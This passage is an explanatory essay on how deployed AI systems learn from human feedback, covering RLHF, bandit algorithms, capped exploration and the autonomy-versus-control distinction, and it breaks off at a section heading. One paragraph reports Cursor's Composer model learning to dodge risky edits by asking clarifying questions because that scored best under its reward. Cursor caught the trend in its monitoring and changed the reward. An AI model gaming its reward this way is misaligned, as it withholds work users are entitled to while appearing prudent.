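# Exploration versus exploitation and autonomy versus control when deployed AI systems learn from human feedback

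## The feedback loop around a deployed AI system

Many AI systems keep changing after their release. The company that runs a system records how people respond to it, uses the record to adjust the system or choose between candidate replacements, and releases a new version. People respond to the new version, and the cycle repeats. Video recommenders have worked roughly this way for years, and some coding assistants now go through the cycle several times a day.

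Anyone who runs such a cycle must choose between exploration and exploitation, and between autonomy and control. A system explores when it tries behaviour that may turn out better or worse than its current behaviour, and exploits when it repeats what already works. It has autonomy when it acts alone, and is under control when a person makes the decision. The two choices are separate, but they are easy to confuse because a cautious company tends to restrict novelty and independence together. Each choice also limits what the other can achieve.

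### One turn of the loop

A coding assistant's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses what to do in a situation, is a language model. The situation is the open file, the recent edits and any instruction the programmer has typed, and the action is a proposed change to the code. The programmer then accepts the change, dismisses it, ignores it and keeps typing, or accepts it and undoes it a few minutes later. Software in the editor logs these reactions, and the vendor condenses them into a *feedback signal*, the human reaction used to update the model. Engineers adjust the model, test the result and decide whether to release it to users.

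Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, completes this loop in about five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the steps for its coding model, Composer, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor serves one saved version of the model to users, collects billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from their sessions, turns them into rewards, updates the model's weights, and evaluates the new version. If the evaluations show no significant regression, the new version goes live. Cursor keeps the loop short so that the training data stay on-policy or nearly so, meaning that they come from the same version that the update changes. Data from older versions would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

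Microsoft's loop for GitHub Copilot is slower and involves more people. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes the model that suggests edits while a programmer types. The model's training reward comes from another language model, which grades each proposed edit. The team uses users' reactions mainly afterwards, when it compares a candidate with the current system in randomised experiments on live users. It counts the suggestions that users accept, dismiss and ignore, along with the characters they accept and have not reverted after 30 seconds or five minutes. Over two phases of work, the team tested 24 candidates this way and selected one in each phase. Users' reactions therefore mostly inform the people who choose between finished models, rather than changing the model's weights as they do at Cursor.

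These counts reflect more than the quality of the model's suggestions. In one Copilot experiment, the team changed the editor but not the model, so that suggestions a user had ignored would not reappear in another form. Dismissals per user fell by 22.4%. Longer suggestions can also raise the count of retained characters, even if users keep the same share of what they accept.

Conversation provides richer but messier signals. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) uses a taxonomy of natural user responses to a chatbot, which includes repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake with or without a correction, asking for clarification, and giving praise. Some of this feedback is unsuitable for general training. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan is stating a personal preference, and a model that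 learned from the remark would start giving vegan recipes to everyone who asked for pasta. The paper therefore uses a language model to screen out feedback that would not apply to all future users with the same question.

The programmers whose habits shape GitHub Copilot's model are not a cross-section of those who use it. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has reserved the right to train on interaction data from Copilot's individual plans, including accepted or modified outputs and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, unless the user opts out. Business and enterprise plans are exempt. GitHub also uses data from Microsoft employees.

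### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy so that it earns more reward. With language the difficulty is that nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, gets round this by learning the reward from people's choices. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out what became the usual recipe, which they applied to OpenAI's GPT-3 with the help of 40 contractors:

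1. The contractors write model answers to a range of prompts, and the developers train the language model to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produces several answers to each prompt and the contractors rank them. From the rankings the developers train a *reward model*, which predicts how much people would prefer a given response. This took 33,000 prompts.
3. The language model answers a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. No person labels anything at this stage.

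The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

The reward model needs some rule that connects a choice between two answers to a numerical score for each. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives as follows. Suppose each response *i* has a hidden positive strength $p_i$. The probability that a judge prefers response *i* to response *j* is then *i*'s share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, gives

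$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores one point higher than the other wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher wins about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, and the correction is stronger in the second case.

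The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to both responses changes nothing. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, and comparisons alone cannot show whether both responses were good or both were poor. This limitation is tolerable when choosing the better of two paragraphs, but it makes the scores a weaker basis for deciding whether a system should act at all.

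Because the reward model only approximates what people want, developers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the updated model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, typically the one from step 1. The update then maximises the expected score minus β times that distance. The larger β is, the closer the updated model stays to the reference model, even when moving away would raise its score.

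Ouyang and colleagues noted that steps 2 and 3 can repeat indefinitely, with new comparisons of the current best policy's outputs used to train a new reward model and then a new policy. In practice, most of their comparisons came from the models of step 1, so they did little of this repetition. Lambert treats RLHF today as one component of a longer training process, alongside methods that reward a model for passing an automatic check, such as a test of whether its answer to a mathematics problem is correct. He also points out that the standard set-up makes two simplifying assumptions, that each prompt comes from a fixed dataset and that the response has no effect on the next prompt. The second assumption fails once the system is in use. When a programmer accepts an assistant's edit, for example, the edit becomes part of the file the assistant works from next.

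### Three kinds of feedback

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) sorts out such effects by distinguishing three kinds of feedback according to what changes.

*Control feedback* changes a system's actions but not the rule that determines them. For example, an ordinary thermostat repeatedly measures the temperature and switches the furnace on or off according to a rule an engineer set in advance. "Control" is used here in the engineering sense of a machine regulating its surroundings, not people's control over the machine.

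*Behavioural feedback* changes the rule a system follows. For example, a smart thermostat can measure how steadily it has held the temperature and adjust how quickly it turns on the furnace. Exploration is a form of behavioural feedback because the system improves its rule by trial and error.

*Exogenous feedback* changes the world that the data come from. For example, YouTube's recommendations may give video-makers a reason to produce attention-grabbing material, including outrage and conspiracy theories, which changes the videos available to recommend.

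All three can occur with a coding assistant, at very different speeds. The assistant responds to each pause in typing, its weights change over hours or months, and programmers may gradually change how they write code because suggestions are available. This last change is easy to miss in a log of accepted and dismissed suggestions.

Behavioural feedback also makes responsibility harder to assign. Gilbert and colleagues ask who is responsible for what a person sees after they watch violent extremist videos and the system learns to offer more of them. They add that none of this requires a reinforcement learning algorithm. When a company's engineers retrain and replace models in response to user data, they call it "human-driven RL". Microsoft's Copilot team fits this description well.

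### Exploration, exploitation, autonomy and control

*Exploration* means trying behaviour whose value is uncertain in order to learn from the result. *Exploitation* means using the behaviour that looks best on present evidence. Gilbert and colleagues imagine a video app that always plays the topic a user has most often watched to the end. This is pure exploitation, and it will never reveal that the same user would have enjoyed something the app has not shown. Exploring would correct that, but the user would see some unwelcome videos, a loss measured as *regret* in the theory of bandit algorithms. In a coding assistant, the model may explore by proposing an unusual edit, or the vendor may explore on a larger scale by giving some users an unproven version of the model.

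*Autonomy* is the extent to which a system acts without a person's approval or involvement. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers choose a system's autonomy, rather than it being determined by ability alone. A developer can require a highly capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a mediocre one run alone on a simple, well-defined task.

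*Control* is people's practical ability to direct, stop, correct or reverse what a system does and how it changes. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) start from a more general idea, the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that this requires, among other things, a working cycle of sensing, decision-making and intervention. A programmer who can undo any edit but cannot tell which one broke the program can intervene but lacks the necessary sensing. Control also differs between parties. The programmer decides what goes into the file, while the vendor decides which model makes the suggestions.

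More autonomy therefore doesn't have to mean less control. Suppose an agent works alone for an hour on a copy of the code, and its user can inspect and discard every change. That user may have more control than one whose agent asks for approval every ten seconds until the user stops reading the requests. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn about the second arrangement because a person whose job is to approve a predetermined decision can give an automated process only the appearance of human oversight.

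They also distinguish *control* from *oversight*, which regulations often conflate. In their usage, control operates before or during a system's operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives against repeating them. It can prevent harm only when it leads to some control. For example, testing a new model for dangerous behaviour before launch is oversight in this sense, and it can protect people only if someone has the power to withhold the model.

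### Why the two trade-offs are distinct

Microsoft's work on Copilot involved a good deal of exploration but gave the system almost no autonomy. Several candidate models that the team tested on users suggested malformed, misplaced or over-eager edits, though an inline suggestion doesn't change the file until the programmer accepts it. This approval step limited the damage, but users still faced interruptions and lost help. When the team tested its final model without the accompanying changes to the editor, dismissals per user rose by about 12% and the number of characters users kept after 30 seconds fell by about 13%.

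The reverse combination, high autonomy with no exploration, is just as easy to build. Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator and which runs continuously in the background of an application, processing large volumes of sums without supervision. They use it to show that an agent can have high autonomy with very few means of action. The agent also explores nothing, because it only repeats one familiar operation.

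### How they are linked

The level of autonomy determines which behaviour the system can try. An assistant that may only propose single edits generates no evidence about whether it could complete a two-hour reorganisation of a codebase. Autonomy also determines what feedback the system receives. Composer receives most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often, which would make feedback rarer but "crisper", because the user would be judging a complete outcome. But a single verdict on a long piece of work gives little indication of which step went wrong.

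Feedback also affects how much autonomy a system is given. A company that wants to remove an approval step will naturally look for justification in the record of users' past reactions, and schemes that grant autonomy in defined levels depend on this kind of evidence. But that record comes from a period when people were checking the system's work. If a programmer accepts a flawed edit and then fixes it, the log still shows an acceptance. Checking whether the edit is still there after five minutes catches some of these cases but misses bugs that appear a month later. Approval rates under supervision are evidence about unsupervised work, but weaker evidence than the number of approvals suggests.

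Training can change how much a system does on its own without anyone having decided that it should. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it did not write, so the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the incentive to ask never reversed, and it would have driven the rate of editing down steeply. The company noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward. A user could have mistaken this behaviour for prudent *deferral*, a system's choice to ask a person or leave the decision to them before acting. It was exploitation, because the model handed the decision back when that was the move that scored best on the evidence from the reward.

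## What trying new behaviour costs, and how to cap the cost

Suppose programmers accept 60% of the edits that a coding assistant suggests, and its vendor has a candidate replacement whose acceptance rate is unknown. The vendor can measure that rate only by giving the candidate some requests that the old model would otherwise have handled. The users who made those requests will get worse edits if the candidate is worse, but if it is better and the vendor never tries it, all later users will miss the improvement.

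### The multi-armed bandit

Mathematicians call this choice the *multi-armed bandit*, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look the same but pay out differently. Aleksandrs Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) sets out the basic version. An algorithm has K options, or *arms*, and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and receives a reward, which in the example is 1 if the programmer accepts the edit and 0 otherwise. It doesn't learn what the other arms would have earned. Each arm's rewards are drawn independently from its own fixed distribution.

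*Regret* is the reward lost by comparison with using the best arm in every round:

$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

Here $\mu(a_t)$ is the average reward of the arm used in round t, and $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm. If programmers would accept only 50% of the candidate's edits, each request sent to the candidate adds 0.10 to regret. If they would accept 65%, each request sent to the old model adds 0.05, so a vendor that never tries the candidate loses 5,000 acceptances over 100,000 requests. Regret is measured only against the best available option, so if the candidate is no better, a vendor that keeps the old model has no regret even though programmers reject 40% of the old model's edits.

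### Four ways to explore

*Explore-then-commit* is the simplest approach. The vendor gives each option a set number of requests, picks the one with the higher acceptance rate, and uses it from then on. An ordinary A/B test has this form. The number of requests depends on how small a difference the vendor wants to detect. With a 5% chance of a false alarm (two-sided) and an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 65%, the usual formula gives

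$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.65 \times 0.35)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

requests per option. If the candidate's true rate is 50%, those trials lose about 147 acceptances. If it is 65%, the loss during the test is smaller, about 74, because half the requests went to the old model. But there is a one-in-five chance that the test misses the improvement and the vendor keeps the old model for the remaining 97,060 requests, which would cost another 4,850. The expected loss is therefore about 1,040, nearly all of it from committing to the wrong model. A test with 99% power would need about 3,440 requests per option and cut that expected loss to about 220. The conventional 80% is a poor choice for a vendor with this much traffic, unless it has good reason to expect the candidate to fail.

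*On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) proves that, for two options with normally distributed rewards and a large number of rounds, the best method that tests and then commits has twice the regret of the best method that never commits. This holds even if the test can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, because an option that looked better during the test may do worse later, and a vendor that has committed to it can no longer respond.

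*Epsilon-greedy* spreads exploration over time by picking an option at random on a small share of requests, ε, and using the option with the best record so far on the rest. If ε is fixed at 10% and there are two options, the worse one keeps receiving 5% of requests indefinitely. A candidate with a 50% acceptance rate would receive about 5,000 of the 100,000 requests and lose about 500 acceptances, most of them long after it was clearly the worse option. Lowering ε over time fixes this, but the schedule still doesn't adjust to the trial results.

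*Upper confidence bound* methods do take account of it. The version called UCB1 tries each option once and then always picks the one with the highest value of

$$\bar{\mu}(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{n(a)}}$$

where $\bar{\mu}(a)$ is the option's average reward so far and $n(a)$ is the number of times the algorithm has used it. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. With 100,000 requests the bonus is 0.48 after 100 trials and 0.13 after 1,470. An option can therefore win because it has done well or because the algorithm has hardly tried it, and each further trial shrinks its bonus. If observed averages stay close to the true rates, UCB1 gives a 50% candidate about 1,730 of the 100,000 requests, for a loss of about 170 acceptances. If the candidate's rate is 65%, the old model receives about 5,350 requests and the loss is about 270.

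*Thompson sampling* replaces the bonus with a random draw. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over each option's true rate, draws one value from each distribution, and uses the option with the highest draw. If rewards are accept-or-reject and every rate is assumed equally likely at the start, S acceptances in N trials give a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and N − S + 1. Suppose the old model's rate is known to be 60%. After 5 acceptances in 10 trials, the candidate's draw exceeds 60% about a quarter of the time, so the candidate gets about a quarter of requests. After 50 in 100, it gets about 2%. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for allocating patients to treatments. Its performance remained an open question until Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, proved that its long-run regret is the lowest possible for accept-or-reject rewards.

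### The least that any algorithm can lose

That level comes from a theorem that Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985. It covers any algorithm that learns reliably, meaning that its regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T whatever the true rates are. For accept-or-reject rewards, as Kaufmann and colleagues state it, the number of times $N_a$ that such an algorithm uses an inferior arm satisfies

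$$\liminf_{T \to \infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]}{\ln T} \geq \frac{1}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_a, \mu^*)}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(u,v) = (1-u)\ln\frac{1-u}{1-v} + u\ln\frac{u}{v}$$

The function kl measures how easy it is to tell two rates apart, and the KL penalty uses the same kind of distance. A candidate that has succeeded in 50% of its trials might have a true rate slightly above 60% and have been unlucky. The algorithm must run enough trials to make this unlikely, and it needs more trials when the two rates are closer.

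For a 50% candidate and a 60% alternative, kl is about 0.0204, which gives 49 trials for each unit of ln T. Over 100,000 requests, that is about 560 trials and 56 lost acceptances. Doubling the traffic adds only about 34 trials. If the candidate's rate is 65% and the algorithm has to learn both rates, it must use the old model about 2,140 times and lose about 107 acceptances. The theorem describes the limit as T grows, so these figures are only a guide for real traffic.

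| Method | Loss if the candidate's rate is 50% | Loss if it is 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Never try the candidate | 0 | 5,000 |
| A/B test, 1,470 requests per option | 147 | about 1,040 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 10% | about 500 | about 250, plus early mistakes |
| UCB1 | about 170 | about 270 |
| Lai–Robbins guide | about 56 | about 107 |

Losses are measured in expected acceptances over 100,000 requests. Refusing to explore is the best policy when the candidate is bad and the worst when it is good, which is why the theorem excludes it. UCB1 does slightly worse than the A/B test with a bad candidate and far better with a good one. This advantage depends on updating after every request, so a vendor that gets its feedback in daily batches would lose some of it.

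### When users only compare

All these methods need a separate reward for each option, but often the only available feedback is a choice between two options. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026) gives the usual reason for relying on choices: absolute ratings can be systematically biased, and trustworthy ones can be difficult or expensive to obtain. In a *dueling bandit*, the algorithm shows a user two options in each round and learns only which one the user prefers.

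The meaning of "best" is then no longer obvious. The natural definition is an option that beats each of the others more than half the time, called a *Condorcet winner*. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) notes that one may not exist. Users might on average prefer short edits to commented ones, commented edits to thorough ones, and thorough edits to short ones. The paper therefore looks for a *Copeland winner*, which always exists: an option that no other option surpasses in the number of others it beats. The Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models rely on, rules out cyclic preferences by giving every option a single score.

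Comparing options in pairs also requires a new definition of regret. *Dueling Bandits With Weak Regret* (2017) distinguishes *weak regret*, which is zero whenever the pair includes the best option, from *strong regret*, which is zero only when the best option fills both places. Weak regret suits a user who sees two edits and can take the better one. To stop incurring strong regret, the algorithm must eventually pair the best option with itself, and the user's choice then provides no information.

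Relying on comparisons need not make learning much slower. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) presents an algorithm whose regret grows with the logarithm of T, as in the ordinary bandit, provided there is a Condorcet winner. In the example, if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and each model's strength equals its odds of acceptance, a 65% candidate would win about 55% of its duels with the old model. About 690 duels would be enough to detect this at the same error rates as before. But a vendor could not tell from those duels whether programmers would accept 65% of the candidate's edits or 6%, which is a serious problem if it has promised not to let quality fall below some level.

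### Capping the loss

Low regret over 100,000 requests is little comfort to a company that cannot afford a bad first week. UCB1 and its relatives explore most at the start, when they know least. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that is keen to improve its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point along the way. They turn this into a constraint. If $\mu_0$ is the average reward of the known behaviour and $I_s$ is the option used in round s, then

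$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{I_s} \geq (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t \quad \text{for every } t$$

After every round, the total expected reward so far must be above a fraction 1 − α of what the known behaviour would have earned. This constraint limits how much worse a new policy may perform than the old one, unlike a KL penalty, which limits how different the two policies are.

Under the constraint, surplus acceptances from the old model must cover the possible shortfall from trials. With α = 5% and a known acceptance rate of 60%, the company must average at least 0.57 acceptances per request. Each request the old model handles yields 0.60 on average, a surplus of 0.03. A candidate might be worthless, so a trial could yield nothing, a shortfall of 0.57. Offsetting each trial therefore takes 19 ordinary requests, which limits trials to 5% of requests. At that rate, 1,470 trials require about 29,400 requests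 in total.

That calculation treats the candidate as possibly worthless right up to the last trial. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, drops this assumption as results come in. In each round it does the following:

1. It finds the option that an ordinary upper confidence bound method would try next.
2. It works out a lower confidence bound for every option, the lowest average reward that is still plausible given the results so far.
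3. It recalculates the account as if that option were used now, valuing all past and present trials at their current lower bounds.
4. If the balance is still at or above zero, it uses the option. Otherwise it uses the known behaviour and makes a deposit.

Because step 3 revalues old trials as well as new ones, good results reduce the loss counted against earlier trials. If the candidate's lower bound is λ, trials can make up at most a share $\alpha\mu_0/(\mu_0 - \lambda)$ of all requests so far. This limit is 5% when λ is zero, 10% when λ is 30%, and 30% when λ is 50%. Once λ reaches 57%, there is no limit.

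The lower bound rises slowly because it has to hold in every round. Under Wu and colleagues' simplest formula, with 95% confidence, a candidate that runs at 65% has a lower bound of about 33% after 400 trials and 47% after 1,470. The company can then reach 1,470 trials after about 6,600 requests, rather than 29,400. If the candidate runs at 50%, it takes about 13,900 requests.

The price of this protection is modest. With K alternatives and n rounds, Wu and colleagues prove that regret is at most of the order of

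$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

where L grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is what an ordinary upper confidence bound method would lose anyway, and the second is the price of the constraint. In the example $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$ is about 33, and halving α to 2.5% would double it. The naive alternative is to use only the known behaviour until the account can cover any plausible loss, and then explore freely. That multiplies the first term by $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is far worse when n is large. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better than theirs in the worst case, even if the constraint applies only in the final round.

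But the account has no upper limit. After 100,000 requests with the old model it holds 3,000 acceptances, enough to allow more than 5,200 worthless suggestions in a row. A sensible algorithm would stop sooner, but the constraint doesn't require it to. The assistant's earlier record would be little help to users who arrived during such a run.

### Stricter and more realistic caps

A later paper, *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), applies the cap to each action separately. Every action must earn at least 1 − α of the baseline's reward, so surplus reward from earlier actions can't offset a bad result. In the example, this would rule out ever trying a 50% candidate or one about which nothing is known. The rule allows learning only if evidence about one behaviour is also evidence about similar ones, as in the linear models the paper studies.

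*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the cap to the rewards a company actually receives instead of their expected values. Actual rewards are closer to what matters to a company, because it loses money in an unlucky run. *SHPRR* (2026) also counts actual results, but its goal is to find the best option before a fixed allowance runs out. In the example, each rejected edit would subtract 0.6 from the allowance and each accepted one would add 0.4. A 50% candidate would use up an allowance of 147 in about 1,470 trials. A 65% candidate would add to the allowance on average, so the method needs a separate limit on the number of trials.

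A percentage cap permits a larger total loss as traffic grows. At α = 5%, the permitted loss is 3,000 acceptances over 100,000 requests and 30,000 over a million. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) instead limits the expected loss relative to the baseline to logarithmic growth over time. It compares this with a 2025 result by Müller and colleagues, who keep the expected loss below a constant but assume that the old policy already gives every option some chance of selection.

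Companies may also be unsure of the old model's rate. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) shows how treating the two models' uncertainty separately can block harmless trials. Suppose the old rate lies somewhere between 55% and 65%, and the candidate is an exact copy of the old model. A test that compares the candidate's worst case with the old model's best case computes 0.55 − 0.95 × 0.65, which is negative, and rejects the copy even though it can't be worse than the original. Cheng's method estimates the difference between the two models directly, so the uncertainty they share cancels out.

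When feedback comes as comparisons, nobody observes the performance level that the cap is supposed to protect. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) shows that reusing the safety test from an earlier conservative algorithm can produce regret that keeps growing in proportion to T, even when the baseline's scores are known exactly. The paper instead defines the cap using each option's probability of beating the best available one, which depends only on differences between scores. When the exploration allowance is used up, its algorithm pairs the baseline with the most informative alternative, because comparing the baseline with itself would provide no information. This counts as safe because the cap applies to the better option in each pair. The guarantee is limited, since a programmer may still have to read a poor edit to reject it.

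### Judging a new policy from old logs

Evaluating a new policy before any user is exposed to it would reduce the risk further. *Safe policy improvement* does this with records already collected under the old policy. The developer replaces the old policy only if those records show, with high confidence, that the new one would have received higher reward.

The standard way to estimate what a new policy would have earned is to reweight the records. Suppose the log holds, for each request i, the situation $x_i$, the action $a_i$, the reward $r_i$ and the probability with which the old policy chose that action. The estimate is

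$$\hat{V}(\pi_{\text{new}}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

Each logged action counts in proportion to how often the new policy would take it compared with the old one. In the capped trial above, 5% of 29,400 requests went to the candidate at random. To estimate what would happen if the candidate handled every request, each of its 1,470 records counts 20 times and the others count zero. If programmers accepted 65% of its edits, the estimate is 65%, and the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 61.6%, which is above 60%, so the candidate passes. With only 10,000 requests in the log, the estimate would be the same, but the lower end would fall to about 59.2% and the old model would stay.

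If the old policy never used the candidate's behaviour, the denominator is zero and the log has no records to reweight. Every acceptance rate from 0% to 100% fits the log equally well, so the lower end of the interval is zero and the test can never accept the candidate. Logging more requests under the old policy does not help, because none of them would include the candidate's behaviour.

The randomness in how language models choose words doesn't solve this problem in practice, because the weights become unmanageably large. If a new model gives each of 100 successive tokens a probability 10% higher than the old model does, the ratio for the whole passage is almost 14,000, and a few such passages can dominate the estimate.

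The other approach is to assume that behaviours resemble one another, so that evidence about one informs the rest. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) makes this assumption but warns that data from a baseline policy alone may be enough to estimate rewards for only a limited range of actions. Cheng tested the effect of this limitation in simulations, each of which gave the algorithm 20 past observations and then 200 rounds with a 5% cap. Cheng's basic method fell back on the baseline in 19.4% of rounds when the past observations covered varied actions, compared with 91.8% when they covered only the baseline. A version that kept reassessing its earlier trials cut the 91.8% figure to 12.1%, but it relied on evidence from new trials, which a developer working only from old logs does not have.

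A small amount of deliberate exploration therefore has a benefit that the regret formula leaves out. The log from the 5% of requests used for one trial can also help to evaluate later candidates, as long as those candidates behave enough like something already in the log.

### Where deployment breaks the assumptions

The guarantees in the basic models rest on stable preferences, independent trials and recoverable mistakes. Deployed assistants strain all three.

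Acceptance rates change over time. Programmers may reject an unfamiliar style of edit for a week and then come to rely on it, so a candidate tested during that week would fail unfairly. Wu and colleagues also analyse the extreme case in which the alternatives' rewards can change in any way while the known behaviour's rewards stay fixed. Their cap still holds, but the term it adds to the regret bound grows from the order of $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$ to the order of its square. In the example, this is an increase from about 33 to about 1,100, before the other factors. They leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this increase. In a real assistant, the old model's acceptance rate may drift too, which would change the level the cap is meant to protect.

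Requests are also not independent, because one programmer sends many of them, often about the same file. Suppose 49 programmers send 30 requests each, and the correlation between any two responses from the same person is 0.1. The 1,470 requests then carry about as much information as 380 independent ones, and the vendor would need about 5,700 to get the information it expected from 1,470. If the vendor ignores this correlation in its analysis, it will release bad candidates more often than its stated error rate suggests.

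The assumption that mistakes are recoverable is the hardest to fix. The models give every outcome a reward between zero and one and add up the rewards, so the most a single trial can lose is one acceptance. This is reasonable for a suggestion that a programmer can dismiss, but not for an agent that can delete a production database, because no number of good edits afterwards would bring the data back.

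## Exploration when language models learn from preferences

A language model has too many possible responses to try each one, as a bandit algorithm can with a short list of options, so what it learns about one response has to carry over to similar ones. Preference training makes this manageable by starting from a model whose responses are mostly sensible and limiting how far updates can move away from it. If developers don't plan for exploration, this limit also determines how much the model explores.

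### What the KL penalty permits

For a prompt x, developers train the policy π to maximise the expected score minus the KL penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here r is the reward model's score, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the updated model's own responses. The policy that maximises J has an exact form, which Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, write as

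$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the reference model proposes a routine edit 95% of the time and an unusual one 5% of the time, and the unusual edit scores one point higher. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the best policy proposes the unusual edit 12.5% of the time. This rises to 89% with β = 0.2 and 99.9% with β = 0.1. A strong penalty therefore protects users if the reward model is wrong about the unusual edit.

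The formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so a response with zero probability stays at zero. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, points out that training under the penalty only reweights responses the base model already supports. A language model gives almost every string of words some probability, but it is often so small that the string will never appear in practice.

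The penalty also leaves some randomness in place. At β = 0.2 the model still proposes the routine edit 11% of the time, which provides a little exploration without any added mechanism. But this exploration is poorly targeted because, unlike an upper confidence bound, it ignores how much evidence there is. The routine edit's share depends only on its score and its starting probability, so it would stay the same even after ten thousand trials had shown the edit to be worse.

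Developers often set the penalty very low. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used a coefficient of 0.001. Since the KL term typically stayed below 100, the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 from the model's reward. A difference of 0.1 corresponds to winning about 52.5% of comparisons instead of 50%. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

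### Offline, periodic and online training

Developers also choose which version of the model produces the responses that people compare. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a report from Google DeepMind, distinguish three arrangements:

- *Offline* training collects every comparison from the starting model, fits a reward model to them, and then optimises the policy.
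- *Periodic* training collects a large batch of comparisons, trains a new reward model and policy, and uses that policy to produce the responses for the next batch.
- *Online* training makes a small adjustment to both the reward model and the policy after every small batch.

Anthropic's roughly weekly updates in 2022 were an early example of periodic training with a large language model. Bai and colleagues had noticed that their reward models became less reliable at high scores. They attributed this to a shortage of data, because the starting model seldom produced excellent responses and raters had therefore seldom compared two of them. So they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added the results to the existing data, and retrained the reward models and policies. They called this "online" but noted that they trained a new model each time instead of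 continuing with the same one.

The data changed as the team had hoped. Their final reward model predicted raters' choices correctly 74% of the time on comparisons from the early models and 67% on comparisons from the retrained ones, because two good responses are harder to tell apart. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the retrained models. Those models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the team ran another experiment that held both constant.

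Bai and colleagues worried that each round of preference training would leave less varied data for the next, because such training tends to make a model's responses less varied. They partly addressed this by serving several saved versions of the model to crowdworkers at once. In periodic and online training, what a model chooses to try influences the updates it receives.

Cost is the main argument against updating more often. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses large batches because updating a language model is expensive. Asghari and colleagues agree that periodic training works better as the period shrinks, but each period requires training new models from scratch. In their experiments, a period was 25,600 comparisons (400 batches of 64), which means about eight rounds of training for 200,000 labels. Their online method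 avoids this expense by adjusting the existing models.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

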